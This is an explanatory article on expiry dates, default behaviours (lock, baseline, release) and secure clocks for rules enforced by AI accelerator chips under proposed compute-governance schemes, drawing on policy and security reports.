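# Expiry dates and secure clocks for rules enforced by AI chips

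## What does it mean for a rule on an AI chip to expire?

Companies train and run large AI models on AI accelerators, chips that specialise in the arithmetic those models need. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), and a leading developer links many thousands of them together. Since 2024 a small group of engineers and policy researchers has proposed that such chips should enforce rules on their own use, for instance a cap on the size of a training run, or a ban on running without a current permit. In most of these proposals, the rule or permit expires after a set term unless someone with the right cryptographic key signs a renewal first. If it expires, the chip's behaviour changes without anyone sending it an order.

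There are practical reasons to focus on chips rather than data or algorithms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that training a large model takes buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, that a state can withhold the chips, and that anyone with access to the chips can count the operations they perform. Few countries make the most advanced chips, so a change to the hardware would need the consent of only a handful of governments.

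### The parts

Firmware is the low-level code that starts a device and runs its components, beneath any software the owner installs. Manufacturers use digital signatures to control it. A signed update is new firmware that the manufacturer has signed with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the update came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered it since. In secure boot, the chip checks the signature at start-up and runs only firmware that passes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how an attacker with the chip in hand can get forged firmware through by disturbing the supply voltage at the instant of the check.

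The more ambitious designs add a second, much smaller processor beside or inside the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls it the guarantee processor. It sits between the accelerator and the outside world, where it can read the instructions and data that pass, and it blocks work that breaks the rules. The rules it currently enforces are the chip's ruleset, which a signed update can replace without changing the hardware. A tamper-detecting enclosure surrounds both processors. If someone forces it open, it wipes the secret keys, and it can also blow microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip.

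One company signs the firmware of an ordinary phone. For a rule that several states share, a single signer would hold too much power, so designers use k-of-n signing. The chip stores the public keys of n approvers (states, blocs or other bodies) and accepts a message only if at least k of them have signed it. With five approvers and a threshold of three, any three can change the rule or block a change. Petrie and Aarne give a few lines of code for this check. The code goes through the signatures, skips any from a signer who is not on the list or has already been counted, verifies the rest, and accepts the message once k signatures have passed.

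### Where the idea came from

The first proposals addressed smuggling. US export controls apply when a chip is sold or shipped, but a smuggled chip works for whoever holds it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed operating licences as a remedy. A security module on the chip would let it run only while it held a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically. In the same month, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, described a very similar mechanism called offline licensing. The chip needs no internet connection, because the licence is a small signed file that can reach it by any route. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares such licences to temporary passwords, each good for a set amount of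 computation.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed the simplest version he could, which a firmware update might deliver to chips already in use. His licence contains the identity of one chip, a serial number for the licence itself, and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence in its memory and checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number, adds the allowance to a meter and starts counting down. At zero it halts until it finds another licence. His sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which lasts a little under eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

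That licence permits a set amount of work and has no end date, so a chip that sits in a warehouse for a year uses up none of it. For a permission to end on a given day, the chip needs the correct date, even in a machine room owned by the person with the most to gain from a slow clock.

The idea of rules that expire by the calendar came with the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a concept that David Dalrymple developed and then elaborated with colleagues at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and elsewhere. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), lists among the parts a real-time clock inside the tamper-detecting enclosure and firmware that several parties jointly renew by periodic broadcast. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), followed in the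 same month. By then the purpose had widened from one government's export controls to rules that rival states would agree on together. In his talk *flexHEG* the next February, Dalrymple (2025) spoke of updating the rules perhaps every ten minutes, over a one-way link that lets rules in but no data out, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency.

Three longer reports of April 2025 are more cautious. For the first generation of devices, their overview, by Petrie and colleagues, drops much of Dalrymple's original vision of chips that check every rule by themselves, report to nobody, and have built-in limits on what future rules may contain. Petrie and colleagues judged key parts of this technically and politically infeasible for now, partly because a chip cannot observe malicious intent, and partly because nobody could justify so much trust in a mechanism that had never been widely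 used. They give three months as an example of an update interval.

Two months later, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presented offline licences, previously a measure against smuggling, as a pause button. Governments or international bodies could halt large-scale AI development by declining to renew them. The cryptography is nearly the same for both uses, but they differ in who holds the keys and which renewals the key holders would refuse.

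### Why a date and not an off signal

A regulator cannot reliably stop an AI chip by sending it an order, because the chip's owner can unplug the network, put the machine in a shielded room or filter out the message. If smugglers have moved the chip, the regulator does not know where to send the order. Petrie and colleagues conclude that a licence that runs out is the only reliable way to build a remote off switch. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, reaches the same view and calls the arrangement a deadman's switch, after controls that cut out when the operator lets go.

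Owners who might otherwise block incoming messages have a reason to let them through, because blocking them would also block the licence renewal. Licences also help with missing chips. If a state reports that a thousand accelerators have gone missing, its treaty partners may suspect that they are running in a secret data centre. The partners do not have to search for the chips; they need only assurance that nobody is issuing licences for them.

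Rulesets also need an expiry date, because a new rule binds only the chips that have installed it, and an owner who prefers the old rule can simply not install the update. In the basic configuration described in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), each update expires after a set period, and the owner must then install a newer one. This deadline also forces owners to install fixes when engineers find a fault in the firmware.

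A chip stops when its licence isn't renewed, whether the authority refused on purpose or a cable was cut, an office was slow or a signing key was lost. In his 2025 design, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time for repairs, with satellite links or hand-carried storage as a backup way to deliver them. He would also keep copies of the signing keys in several places, since an attacker who destroyed every copy would disable every chip for good. Expiry is also slow, because an authority that signs a three-month licence for a chip gives up the power to stop it for those three months.

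### What carries the date

An expiry date can apply to the licence, the ruleset, or the authority's right to make rules, but discussions of expiring controls often don't distinguish between them.

A licence covers one chip or one owner's chips, so its lapse affects no one else. The authority therefore has discretion to renew one company's licences and refuse another's. A ruleset is normally the same for everyone, so its lapse affects every chip that runs it. Petrie and Aarne connect the two by having each licence specify the oldest ruleset version it is valid with. A chip with a current licence then also stops if its ruleset is older than that version.

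The expiry of a rule does not end the authority's right to make new ones. In the basic flexHEG configuration, the factory loads the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor when it assembles the device. Each update the approvers sign has a lifetime, but the configuration sets no limit on how long they can keep signing updates. The approvers can change their own membership. Petrie and Aarne allow an update to change who may sign the next one, and Dalrymple wants a quorum that can change the quorum, along with updates that permanently rule out certain future rules. These changes happen only if the approvers choose to make them. If the authority had a fixed term, its power would end on a known day unless another body, such as a conference of member states, extended it.

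Ending the authority would not by itself free the chips. If they still required signed licences, nobody could renew those licences when they ran out. Each chip's behaviour after its last licence ended would depend on its built-in default. Under default to lock, the chip stops working. Under default to baseline, it falls back to a fixed, more restrictive ruleset that still allows some uses. Under default to release, the rule stops applying and the chip runs freely. The flexHEG reports concentrate on locking and the baseline. The closest they come to release is the binding commitment, a rule that owners impose on their own chips for a fixed period and cannot lift before it ends.

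### What exists at the end of 2026

Many of the components are in production. Nvidia's documentation for the H100, which went on sale in 2022, lists secure boot and protection against loading older firmware, according to Petrie's 2024 paper. CNAS found similar features on chips from AMD, Apple and Intel, and noted that some commercial hardware already runs on operating licences. These features guard against ordinary attackers, but CNAS warned that commercial versions generally do not withstand a well-resourced opponent with physical access to the hardware, which is the kind of opponent an international agreement has to assume.

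The dated ruleset that several states would sign is still only a design. The hope was to have convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026 Ansari still rated on-chip metering, the counting that many licences depend on, as technically plausible but without working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention one flexHEG prototype, which measures a chip's power draw, so work on monitoring has at least begun. They estimate that adding purpose-built hardware to leading chips would take one to four years, and that older chips would stop being useful at the frontier 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. If a manufacturer started now, both steps would be complete between the summer of 2030 and late 2034. Changes to firmware alone could come much sooner, but would give weaker protection.

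American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, which would require a way of tracking advanced AI chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows for facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip. All three would show where a chip is, but none would make it stop working after a set period. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed they could implement tracking, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). He added that they never put this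 in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

In mid-November the bill was a candidate for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had cleared a group of export-control measures to join that package, which Congress had not yet passed. The main measure would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. That rule has a term, but it would bind the seller and would not change the chip.

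The nearest thing to a body that could sign renewals on behalf of many states is a UN request for a framework. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). It could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council which institutions he had in mind, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a voice, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives them all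 the same evidence. Those roles are very different from holding a key that thousands of data centres depend on. Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the main states would probably have to set up a new international body to coordinate and oversee such a system.

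## What should the chip do when the date passes?

Suppose a data centre's chips run a ruleset that expires at midnight on 31 March. That evening, half the chips are partway through a large training run and the other half are serving a finished model to customers. At midnight, the guarantee processor in each device compares its clock with the date in the ruleset, checks for a newer ruleset with enough valid signatures, and finds none.

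All three defaults use this check but differ in what the chip does next. Under default to lock, both halves of the data centre stop. Under default to baseline, the training run stops, but customers may still get answers. Under default to release, nothing visibly changes at midnight, but from then on the owner can start a training run of any size.

The most developed design for shared rules is the basic configuration in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. When an update expires, the device locks down or reverts to a restrictive baseline. Either way, the owner can do less after the date than before it, because the permission to compute expires while the restriction continues. A sunset clause in a statute has the opposite effect, since the law lapses if legislators do nothing. A chip rule works like a sunset clause only if the chip defaults to release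 when the date passes.

### Default to lock

In Petrie's 2024 licensing design, a chip that runs out of licences returns an error message and refuses all computation until a new licence arrives. The lock does no damage, so the chip then works as before. Owners could load several licences ahead of time so that a late delivery doesn't interrupt their work, but each spare licence also delays the day on which the regulator could stop the chip.

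Designs differ in how completely the chip stops. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* allows either a shutdown or a severe slowdown. In the RAND scheme, as Ansari reports it, a chip with an expired licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. That is a crude baseline, and a large owner might still find it useful, since on paper 100,000 chips at 1% do as much arithmetic as 1,000 chips at full speed. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a design for governing AI agents that are already in use, requires a full stop when a licence runs out. It also requires that chips can run models without needing to reach the licensing authority, so an outage there would do harm only when a renewal was due.

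The main argument for a lock is that it keeps every chip on the current rules. Without one, states could ask owners to prove which ruleset their chips are running and threaten retaliation against anyone who falls behind. But an owner could prove that the new version was installed and then quietly go back to the old one. Even if the hardware prevented this, a state could delay its own installation until its rivals had installed theirs, and for a while only that state could break the new rule. A lock limits that delay to the time left before the old ruleset expires.

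A lock is also the easiest default to build. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take about three months of work and a more robust version six. The estimates were rough, made without access to the chips' internal designs, and were for a version that a skilled attacker could defeat physically. Two years later Ansari still listed off-switches and licence-based disablement among the mechanisms that need research and development.

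The argument against it is that a diplomatic failure becomes an industrial one. If the approvers cannot agree on the next update, every device locks, including those that run services nobody has any quarrel with. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also describes a worse case, in which one approver has secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips. By refusing to sign, it could shut down everyone else's chips and keep its own running. (Even without such a trick, the threat of a shutdown gives approvers leverage over each other, a subject for a later section.)

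The basic configuration therefore requires every approver's signature for a new ruleset but lets a smaller fraction, such as a majority, extend the current one. If the approvers disagree over new rules, the old rules stay in force, and the chips lock only if too few approvers will sign even an extension. Another option is to lock chips that develop new models and set a milder default for those that run finished ones, particularly in critical systems. In the example, the training run would stop on 1 April and the customer service would carry on. The fallback for the second group would have to reliably prevent anyone from using those chips for development.

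### Default to baseline

The baseline ruleset sits in the device from the start. Petrie and colleagues suggest two kinds of work that it could always allow.

One option is to let the chip keep running any workload, as long as it is in a small enough cluster. The guarantee processor would have to confirm how many chips are connected to it and that the links leading out of the group are too slow for it to work as part of a larger cluster. Designers would set the size limit near what a malicious buyer could build from consumer hardware anyway, because a stricter limit would burden honest owners and stop few malicious ones.

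The other is a list of workloads that some authority has signed as safe, such as a particular model running with particular safeguards or a common scientific simulation. The chip would run these indefinitely, even in a large cluster. If the customer service in the example uses a model on the list, it continues without interruption. Petrie and colleagues imagine that most chips serving finished models would run permanently on the baseline, and owners would apply for a licence only when they want to develop something. Expiry dates would then have no effect on much of the industry.

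The baseline has been compared to a bill of rights, because it limits what anyone can do to an owner by withholding a signature. A baseline could also make other compromises easier. The extension mechanism would matter less if expiry were no longer a disaster, and a state might accept k-of-n signing without a veto of its own if it could fall back to the baseline whenever it lost a vote. But major states would probably still refuse any arrangement that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely.

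If nobody can revoke an owner's right to the baseline, nobody can be sure of correcting its code either. Engineers who find a loophole in an ordinary ruleset can fix it in the next update, and the expiry date forces owners to install the fix. An owner who profits from a loophole in the baseline can let the ruleset expire and use the loophole. The list of approved workloads has a similar problem, because a model's dangers may come to light long after someone has signed it as safe. If a single state could add entries to the list, it could also exempt its own work from the common rules. For reasons like these, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls a baseline very challenging to implement in early versions of the technology and suggests that it could perhaps come later.

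Designers would also have to decide how much use to allow after the date passes. Petrie and Aarne point out that a generous baseline undermines the rules it replaces, while a very tight one is almost the same as locking the chip. The right level may also change over time. A limit on cluster size relies on slow links to prevent separate clusters from training one model together, but Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. He found no quantitative analysis of what bandwidth limit would stop frontier training while still permitting other large-scale computing.

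An owner could also divide a forbidden run into a series of permitted ones, each starting where the last left off. To counter this in compute caps generally, Petrie and Aarne propose a compulsory delay before a chip accepts data from outside its own workload. With a cap of 10^26 operations per workload and a delay of three months, an owner who wanted to reach 10^27 would need ten restarts and at least 30 months. The delay slows the evasion but doesn't prevent it, and it depends on counting operations accurately across many chips, a part of the design that hasn't been built.

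A fallback could avoid some of these judgements by slowing AI work in general. Ma, Forzani and colleagues simulated limits on parts of a chip's memory system, such as the size and speed of a shared cache, in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026). Cutting one of these resources to an eighth reduced the speed of language-model workloads by up to 80%, while most of the six other kinds of program they tried slowed far less. However, they simulated running finished models, and the rules discussed here are mostly about training. They also assumed that no attacker could alter the chip itself.

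### Default to release

Under default to release, the guarantee processor stops blocking work once the date passes, unless it has received a renewal by then. An owner who dislikes the rule can disconnect the chip from the network and wait for the rule to expire, whereas under a lock, disconnecting would cut off the owner's next licence. The owner would also gain from a clock that runs fast, whereas under a lock a slow clock helps. Release alone therefore cannot hold an unwilling owner to a rule that others want to renew. Those who want the renewal would need a separate way to check that it was installed, and some penalty if it was not.

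Letting a rule lapse on its expiry date works much better when owners want to be bound. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments of this kind, and an owner can use the chips to prove to others that a commitment is in place. Two rival developers could each make the same promise on condition that the other did too. To avoid a gap when the commitments expire, they could agree to renew early, so that a party intending to quit would reveal this while its chips were still bound. Chips cannot easily enforce conditional promises, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that the parties take turns, each committing a fraction of its chips in every round. If one party failed to commit its next share, the other would have tied up only part of its hardware.

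The case for release is that it limits the approvers' power. The rule ends unless they renew it each term, so a rule they have abused or forgotten lapses without anyone having to get it repealed. If the signing body collapses or loses its keys, the chips keep working without the rule, whereas a lock would leave them permanently unusable. Ansari considers the main obstacle to remote disablement to be that many states will not accept the geopolitical leverage it gives other countries over their chips. Release addresses this objection because approvers cannot switch off chips by withholding renewal.

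If a safety rule lapses on its release date, it can end because of a deadlock, even when every approver wants some rule and they disagree only about its wording. It also ends for everyone on the same day, known in advance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls the danger here a compute overhang, meaning a large stock of computing power that owners can turn to forbidden methods as soon as the rule restraining it is gone. The report raises this as a weakness of agreements that rely on verification alone, in which nothing in the chip prevents a violation, and warns of a sudden unravelling followed by a very fast and dangerous race. A release date would create the same conditions on a schedule. Without one, a state that wanted to leave would have to go back to making chips without guarantee processors, which would give the others time to react.

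How likely such a race is depends on whether anyone would want it. The same report offers a simple model of a state deciding whether to break an agreement, and the arithmetic fits a state that is deciding whether to sign a renewal. Keeping the agreement has a value of 1. Winning a race has a value of U, and losing it or ending in catastrophe is worth 0. If p is the chance of catastrophe and q is the state's chance of winning when there is none, racing is worth

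U × (1 − p) × q.

The report's example takes U as 1.5 and p as 10%. Racing is then the worse choice for any state with less than about a 74% chance of winning. Two evenly matched rivals would each value a race at 0.675, so both would be worse off if the rule lapsed. A state that rated its chances at 80% would value the race at 1.08 and prefer the lapse. Under release, that state could start the race without cheating by refusing to sign, whereas under a lock its refusal would stop its own chips along with everyone else's.

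These results depend a lot on the assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, the same confident state values racing at 0.96 and would sign. If winning is worth 2, with the risk back at 10%, a 56% chance of victory is enough to make racing attractive. The model also counts losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe. The report concedes that this is unrealistic, and it may make racing look less tempting than it is. Still, the model shows that the states to worry about under release are those that believe they are well ahead and that the risks are small.

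A late renewal also fixes less if the chips were released than if they were locked. If the approvers agree in June, locked chips resume work after losing two months. Released chips can come back under the rule, but any model that someone trained on them in April and May still exists.

### Rules that can only loosen

A ratchet protects owners without any expiry date. It allows each new ruleset to be more permissive than the last, but not stricter. The easiest way to build one is to stop forcing updates, because owners will then install an update only if it lets them do something new. Someone who buys such a chip knows from the beginning the strictest rules it will ever enforce, since no later update can, for example, make it report to a government server.

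Under a ratchet, the existing rule stays in force if the approvers deadlock, so the chips neither stop working nor become unrestricted. This makes a ratchet more stable than a lock or a release, but if the approvers ever stopped functioning, the last ruleset would bind the chips for as long as they ran.

The drawback is that nobody can force a repair. If the original firmware fails to block something it should have blocked, owners who benefit will leave it unrepaired. The approvers also cannot tighten the rules when new evidence of danger appears, or add a licence requirement they did not think of at the start. The baseline has the same weakness, because any firm promise never to make a rule stricter also prevents compulsory fixes.

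A ratchet therefore has to start very strict. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a possible first ruleset that bans all computation above a moderate size, with exceptions added as particular kinds of work prove safe. Governments might accept this after a serious incident that convinced them the risks were real but left their extent unclear. Almost all existing chips would be outside the scheme at first. The restricted chips could first be used in data centres that run approved models, and research could move onto them gradually, after a pause. Chip owners would be under some pressure to update even if nobody forced them to, because newer devices could refuse to share advanced models with any device that couldn't prove it was running recent firmware. But as algorithms improve, computations below the original limit may become dangerous, and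 the ratchet would prevent anyone from lowering that limit.

### What a lapse leaves in the device

Whichever default applies, the guarantee processor, the tamper-detecting enclosure and the approvers' public keys are all still in the device on 1 April. A locked chip needs them to recognise the renewal that would unlock it. In a released chip they are a control that is switched off but could be switched back on. The approvers could sign a new ruleset the next day, and the chip would accept it if the owner installed it.

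Owners might have little choice about accepting an update that restores a lapsed rule. To get licensing firmware onto chips that had already been sold, Petrie suggested making the update a condition of the warranty, or of favourable treatment under export controls when buying more chips. Either inducement would work equally well on chips whose rule had lapsed. The manufacturer also keeps the key that signs ordinary firmware, and in Petrie's design that firmware contains the regulator's public key, so a routine update could bring a licence requirement back.

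The enclosure has no expiry date either. Petrie and colleagues want its tamper response to be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The response would stay active after a ruleset ended, and a technician could still destroy a released device by opening it. The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* lists a more drastic option, a fail-safe that triggers the self-destruct mechanism when the device loses power. A flat battery could then ruin a chip whose rules had all expired.

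To end the approvers' control of the chip, a sunset would have to revoke their signing keys. Since the approvers can change their own membership, they could in principle sign a ruleset that removes every signer from the list on a given date. As Petrie and Aarne note, making that a firm promise would require a part of the guarantee logic that no later update could alter. After that date, the approvers could never regain control of the chip, and no one could fix a security flaw in its guarantee processor if the fix needed an approved update.

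The table compares the three defaults when the date passes and no renewal has arrived.

| Default | Safety | Continuity of service | Protection of owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | Every chip is on current rules or switched off, but an approver with a secret way around the lock could disable its rivals' chips | A deadlock or a late delivery stops all work, including harmless services | Weak: the owner needs the approvers' consent every term |
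| Baseline | Large training runs stop, but flaws in the baseline may stay open for good | Small clusters and approved workloads continue | Moderate: some uses are beyond anyone's power to withdraw |
| Release | The rule ends for everyone at once, and a race may follow | Nothing stops | Strong, as long as nobody uses the remaining keys and firmware to bring the rule back |

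## How can a chip tell that the term is over?

The check at midnight on 31 March works only if the device has the right date. Some designs count the chip's activity instead of using a date. Counting limits how much work a chip can do before someone has to sign again, but the owner chooses when to do that work, so a count cannot end a rule on an agreed day.

### Counting work instead of days

Petrie chose clock cycles for his 2024 licence because every AI chip can count them and because they track the time a chip spends in use more closely than other measures do, which gives regulators a simple quantity to write rules about. A chip probably also has several hardware clocks, which its firmware could compare to detect tampering. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* reports that the RAND researchers who proposed offline licensing also considered other quantities,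 such as energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory. Chips already keep many of these counts to help programmers find faults, but the user can reset them, so a licence needs a separate meter that only a new licence can refill. Ansari calls on-chip counting of operations the most technically ambitious monitoring proposal.

Petrie's sample licence runs out in 7.7 days only if the chip works continuously. Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could secretly leave chips unused to save up their allowance. Suppose a regulator gives each chip twelve licences, enough for a full quarter, and the owner runs the chips half the time. At the end of the quarter, each chip has about six licences left, enough for some 46 days of work at full speed. The owner can use them at any time, including after the regulator has stopped signing new ones.

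Petrie calls this stockpiling. He proposes making each chip prove by attestation that it has used its old licences before the regulator issues more. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a fuller version called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do and outsiders check it, for instance by rerunning some of the declared work. These records should expose idle chips, but only where the regulator knows who has the chips and can ask for the records. A smuggled chip sends no reports, but it also gets no new licences, so it can run only until it has used up its stock.

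Petrie's 2025 off-switch makes stockpiling much harder, because the exchange has to start inside the chip. He would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the AI chip. Each block controls some simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and keeps its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. The procedure has four steps:

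1. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and the owner passes it to the authoriser, the body with the power to sign.
2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid for that nonce alone.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
4. The block subtracts one for every operation it lets through, and at zero it stops letting them through.

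Petrie estimates that 10,000 such blocks would add about 0.5% to the area of a chip like Nvidia's H100.

An owner cannot stockpile these licences, because each one is issued for a number that the running chip has just produced. Unused allowance can build up only inside the chip, and a power cut erases it.

The chip in this scheme has no calendar, so the authoriser has to track the date. If the authoriser stops signing on 31 March, each chip can still do whatever work its allowance covers, and the owner can delay that work. A cluster with three days of allowance could run at full speed until 3 April, or sit idle with the power on and run for three days in July. Because the total is capped, a regulator who mainly fears another large training run might accept this. The scheme would not be enough for an agreement that needs every chip on the same ruleset by the same day.

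Starting from zero also has a drawback, because every restart needs a new exchange for every block. If the link to the authoriser is down at the time, the chip stays idle until somebody carries the nonces out and the licences back by another route. Sending out the nonces may also raise concerns at data centres that keep their machines off the internet, as Petrie concedes. He puts the nonces at about 10 kilobytes. If his figure is for one chip, a site with 100,000 chips would send out about a gigabyte of random numbers at each renewal, and a security officer could not tell them apart from encrypted secrets.

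Counting is a particularly bad fit for default to release, and none of these designs combines the two. Suppose a rule lapses after the chip has run a set number of cycles, which the approvers chose to cover 90 days at 60% use. An owner who wants to be rid of the rule can run meaningless calculations around the clock and reach the end in 54 days. Under a lock, running the chip nonstop would only make it shut down sooner.

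### What a date requires

A rule that ends on a calendar day needs a real-time clock. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* distinguishes this from a counter that tracks cycles or the time since the chip last started. A real-time clock lets the chip refuse a licence after a stated day, so stockpiled licences stop working. Petrie and Aarne include accurate timekeeping among the 25 requirements for their design. In the basic configuration described in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an onboard clock tracks the lifetime of each ruleset.

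The clock has to start with the right date, run at a steady rate, and keep running while the machine is off. *A Hybrid Edge-Cloud Architecture for Low-Latency Entitlement Verification in Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) describes a way for streaming devices to check locally what a customer is entitled to watch. It notes that clocks in low-cost electronics often drift, or reset after a long time without power, so an entitlement that has ended can look valid again. In its design, the device checks its clock at start-up and, if the clock is far off the correct time, ignores its local record and has to check with the server.

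That works for a television with a broadband connection. An AI chip's owner may want to keep it offline, whether to evade the rules or for legitimate security reasons. If the chip refused to run until it had contacted a server, every flat battery at an offline site would cause an outage.

### How much honest drift matters

Ordinary inaccuracy causes little trouble. Engineers give the drift of a clock in parts per million, and one part per million adds up to a second in about eleven and a half days. The Network Time Protocol (NTP), which computers use to set their clocks over a network, has a tolerance of 15 parts per million, according to Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *TriHaRd*. A 90-day term has 7,776,000 seconds, so a clock that drifted at that rate for the whole term, with no correction, would be wrong by

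7,776,000 × 15 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 117 seconds,

or just under two minutes. At 210 parts per million, which is 14 times worse, the error is about 27 minutes.

Both rates are realistic for servers. Bettinger and colleagues measured drift of hundreds of parts per million in an earlier protocol for keeping time on protected servers, even when nobody was attacking it. Their own protocol held drift to about 0.3 parts per million, which would add up to a little over two seconds in 90 days. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* assumes that AI accelerators last around three years. A clock that drifted at 210 parts per million for three years without correction would end up five and a half hours off.

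An uncalibrated oscillator could be much worse. If it were wrong by 1%, a 90-day term would end almost 22 hours early or late. The approvers could allow for that by signing each renewal a few days ahead. Drift would matter more for very short terms, such as the ten-minute updates Dalrymple had in mind, but the device would also have a chance to correct its clock at each update.

The difficulty is protecting the clock from the device's owner, rather than making it accurate. The owner controls the power supply, the temperature and the network cable in the building where the device sits. If a lock takes effect on the expiry date, the owner gains by keeping the clock from reaching that date.

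### Clocks inside the machine

The simplest source of time is an oscillator, a crystal or circuit that ticks at a known rate. A device can measure elapsed time by counting the ticks, but the approvers have to trust that nobody has changed the rate. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests a secure counter that can only go up and that continuously corrects itself for temperature and pressure. The device could delete its licensing keys if its sensors gave abnormal readings. The report lists preventing someone from slowing the counter, for example through the power supply, as a problem that still needs research.

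An oscillator stops when it loses power, and when it restarts, nothing in the chip shows how long it was off. A battery solves this if it is inside the tamper-detecting enclosure, where the owner can't remove it. The approvers must then trust the enclosure, the battery and the factory that set the date. The battery has to last through shipping, storage and repairs as well as normal use. The same report suggests several layers. Large batteries outside the secure boundary would supply most of the power. If someone removed them, smaller batteries inside would trigger a protective response after a delay long enough for ordinary maintenance. Capacitors could trigger the response if the inner batteries ran low sooner than expected.

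Adding a clock to such an enclosure should not be hard, since an enclosure that destroys keys when someone opens it generally needs a battery already. Manufacturers have protected small cryptographic processors this way for decades. Petrie and Aarne expect that the technique could carry over to AI accelerators if engineers can adapt it to their shape and heat. If the battery fails, the device should, for safety, assume whichever date keeps the restriction in place. This means treating the term as over under default to lock or baseline, and the rule as still in force under default to release.

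Many computers already contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip that stores keys and can sign a reading of its own clock. Obtaining a verified reading takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, according to Bettinger and colleagues, which makes no difference to a three-month term. The approvers would have to trust the TPM's manufacturer and its settings, because an attacker who misconfigures a TPM can make its clock run up to 32.5% fast or slow. They would also need assurance that nobody delays the reading on its way to the AI chip. Like a bare oscillator, the TPM's clock advances only while it has power.

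Server CPUs have a time-stamp counter, a register that rises at a fixed rate on recent Intel models. On an ordinary machine, the operating system can rewrite it. The hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer, can also shift or scale the value each of them reads. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which isolate a virtual machine from whoever operates the computer, both protect the counter. TDX does not allow software inside the protected machine to write to it, and if the hypervisor shifts the counter while the machine is paused, the machine reports an error when it tries to resume. With SEV-SNP, the hypervisor and other virtual machines can change the counter without affecting the value a protected machine reads, which keeps rising steadily.

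Microsoft, Google and IBM all offer such virtual machines in their clouds, so this is one of the few trusted time sources customers can rent today. The approvers would have to trust Intel or AMD and all the software inside the protected machine. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) points out that this software includes an entire operating system, which is hard to audit, and that researchers are still studying how attackers could get in. Intel's older SGX technology protects a single program, which is easier to audit, but its time source lies outside the protected area. Triad and TriHaRd are meant to compensate for that by having several machines check each other's clocks.

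The protected counter is also on the CPU, not the AI accelerator. It would suit the cheapest option that Petrie and Aarne consider, in which the checks run as software on the CPUs that manage the accelerators. They note that such software can help show how someone used the hardware but cannot stop an owner from running different software. To enforce an expiry date, the guarantee processor would need a clock it could read directly.

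These internal sources measure how much time has passed since a starting point, which something else has to supply. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how far people can trust digital clocks, criticises several trusted timing services for lacking a secure way to synchronise with the outside world. They include the secure timer in Arm's TrustZone and T3E, a system that takes its time from a TPM. Such a service can establish that ten days have passed, but not the dates of those days.

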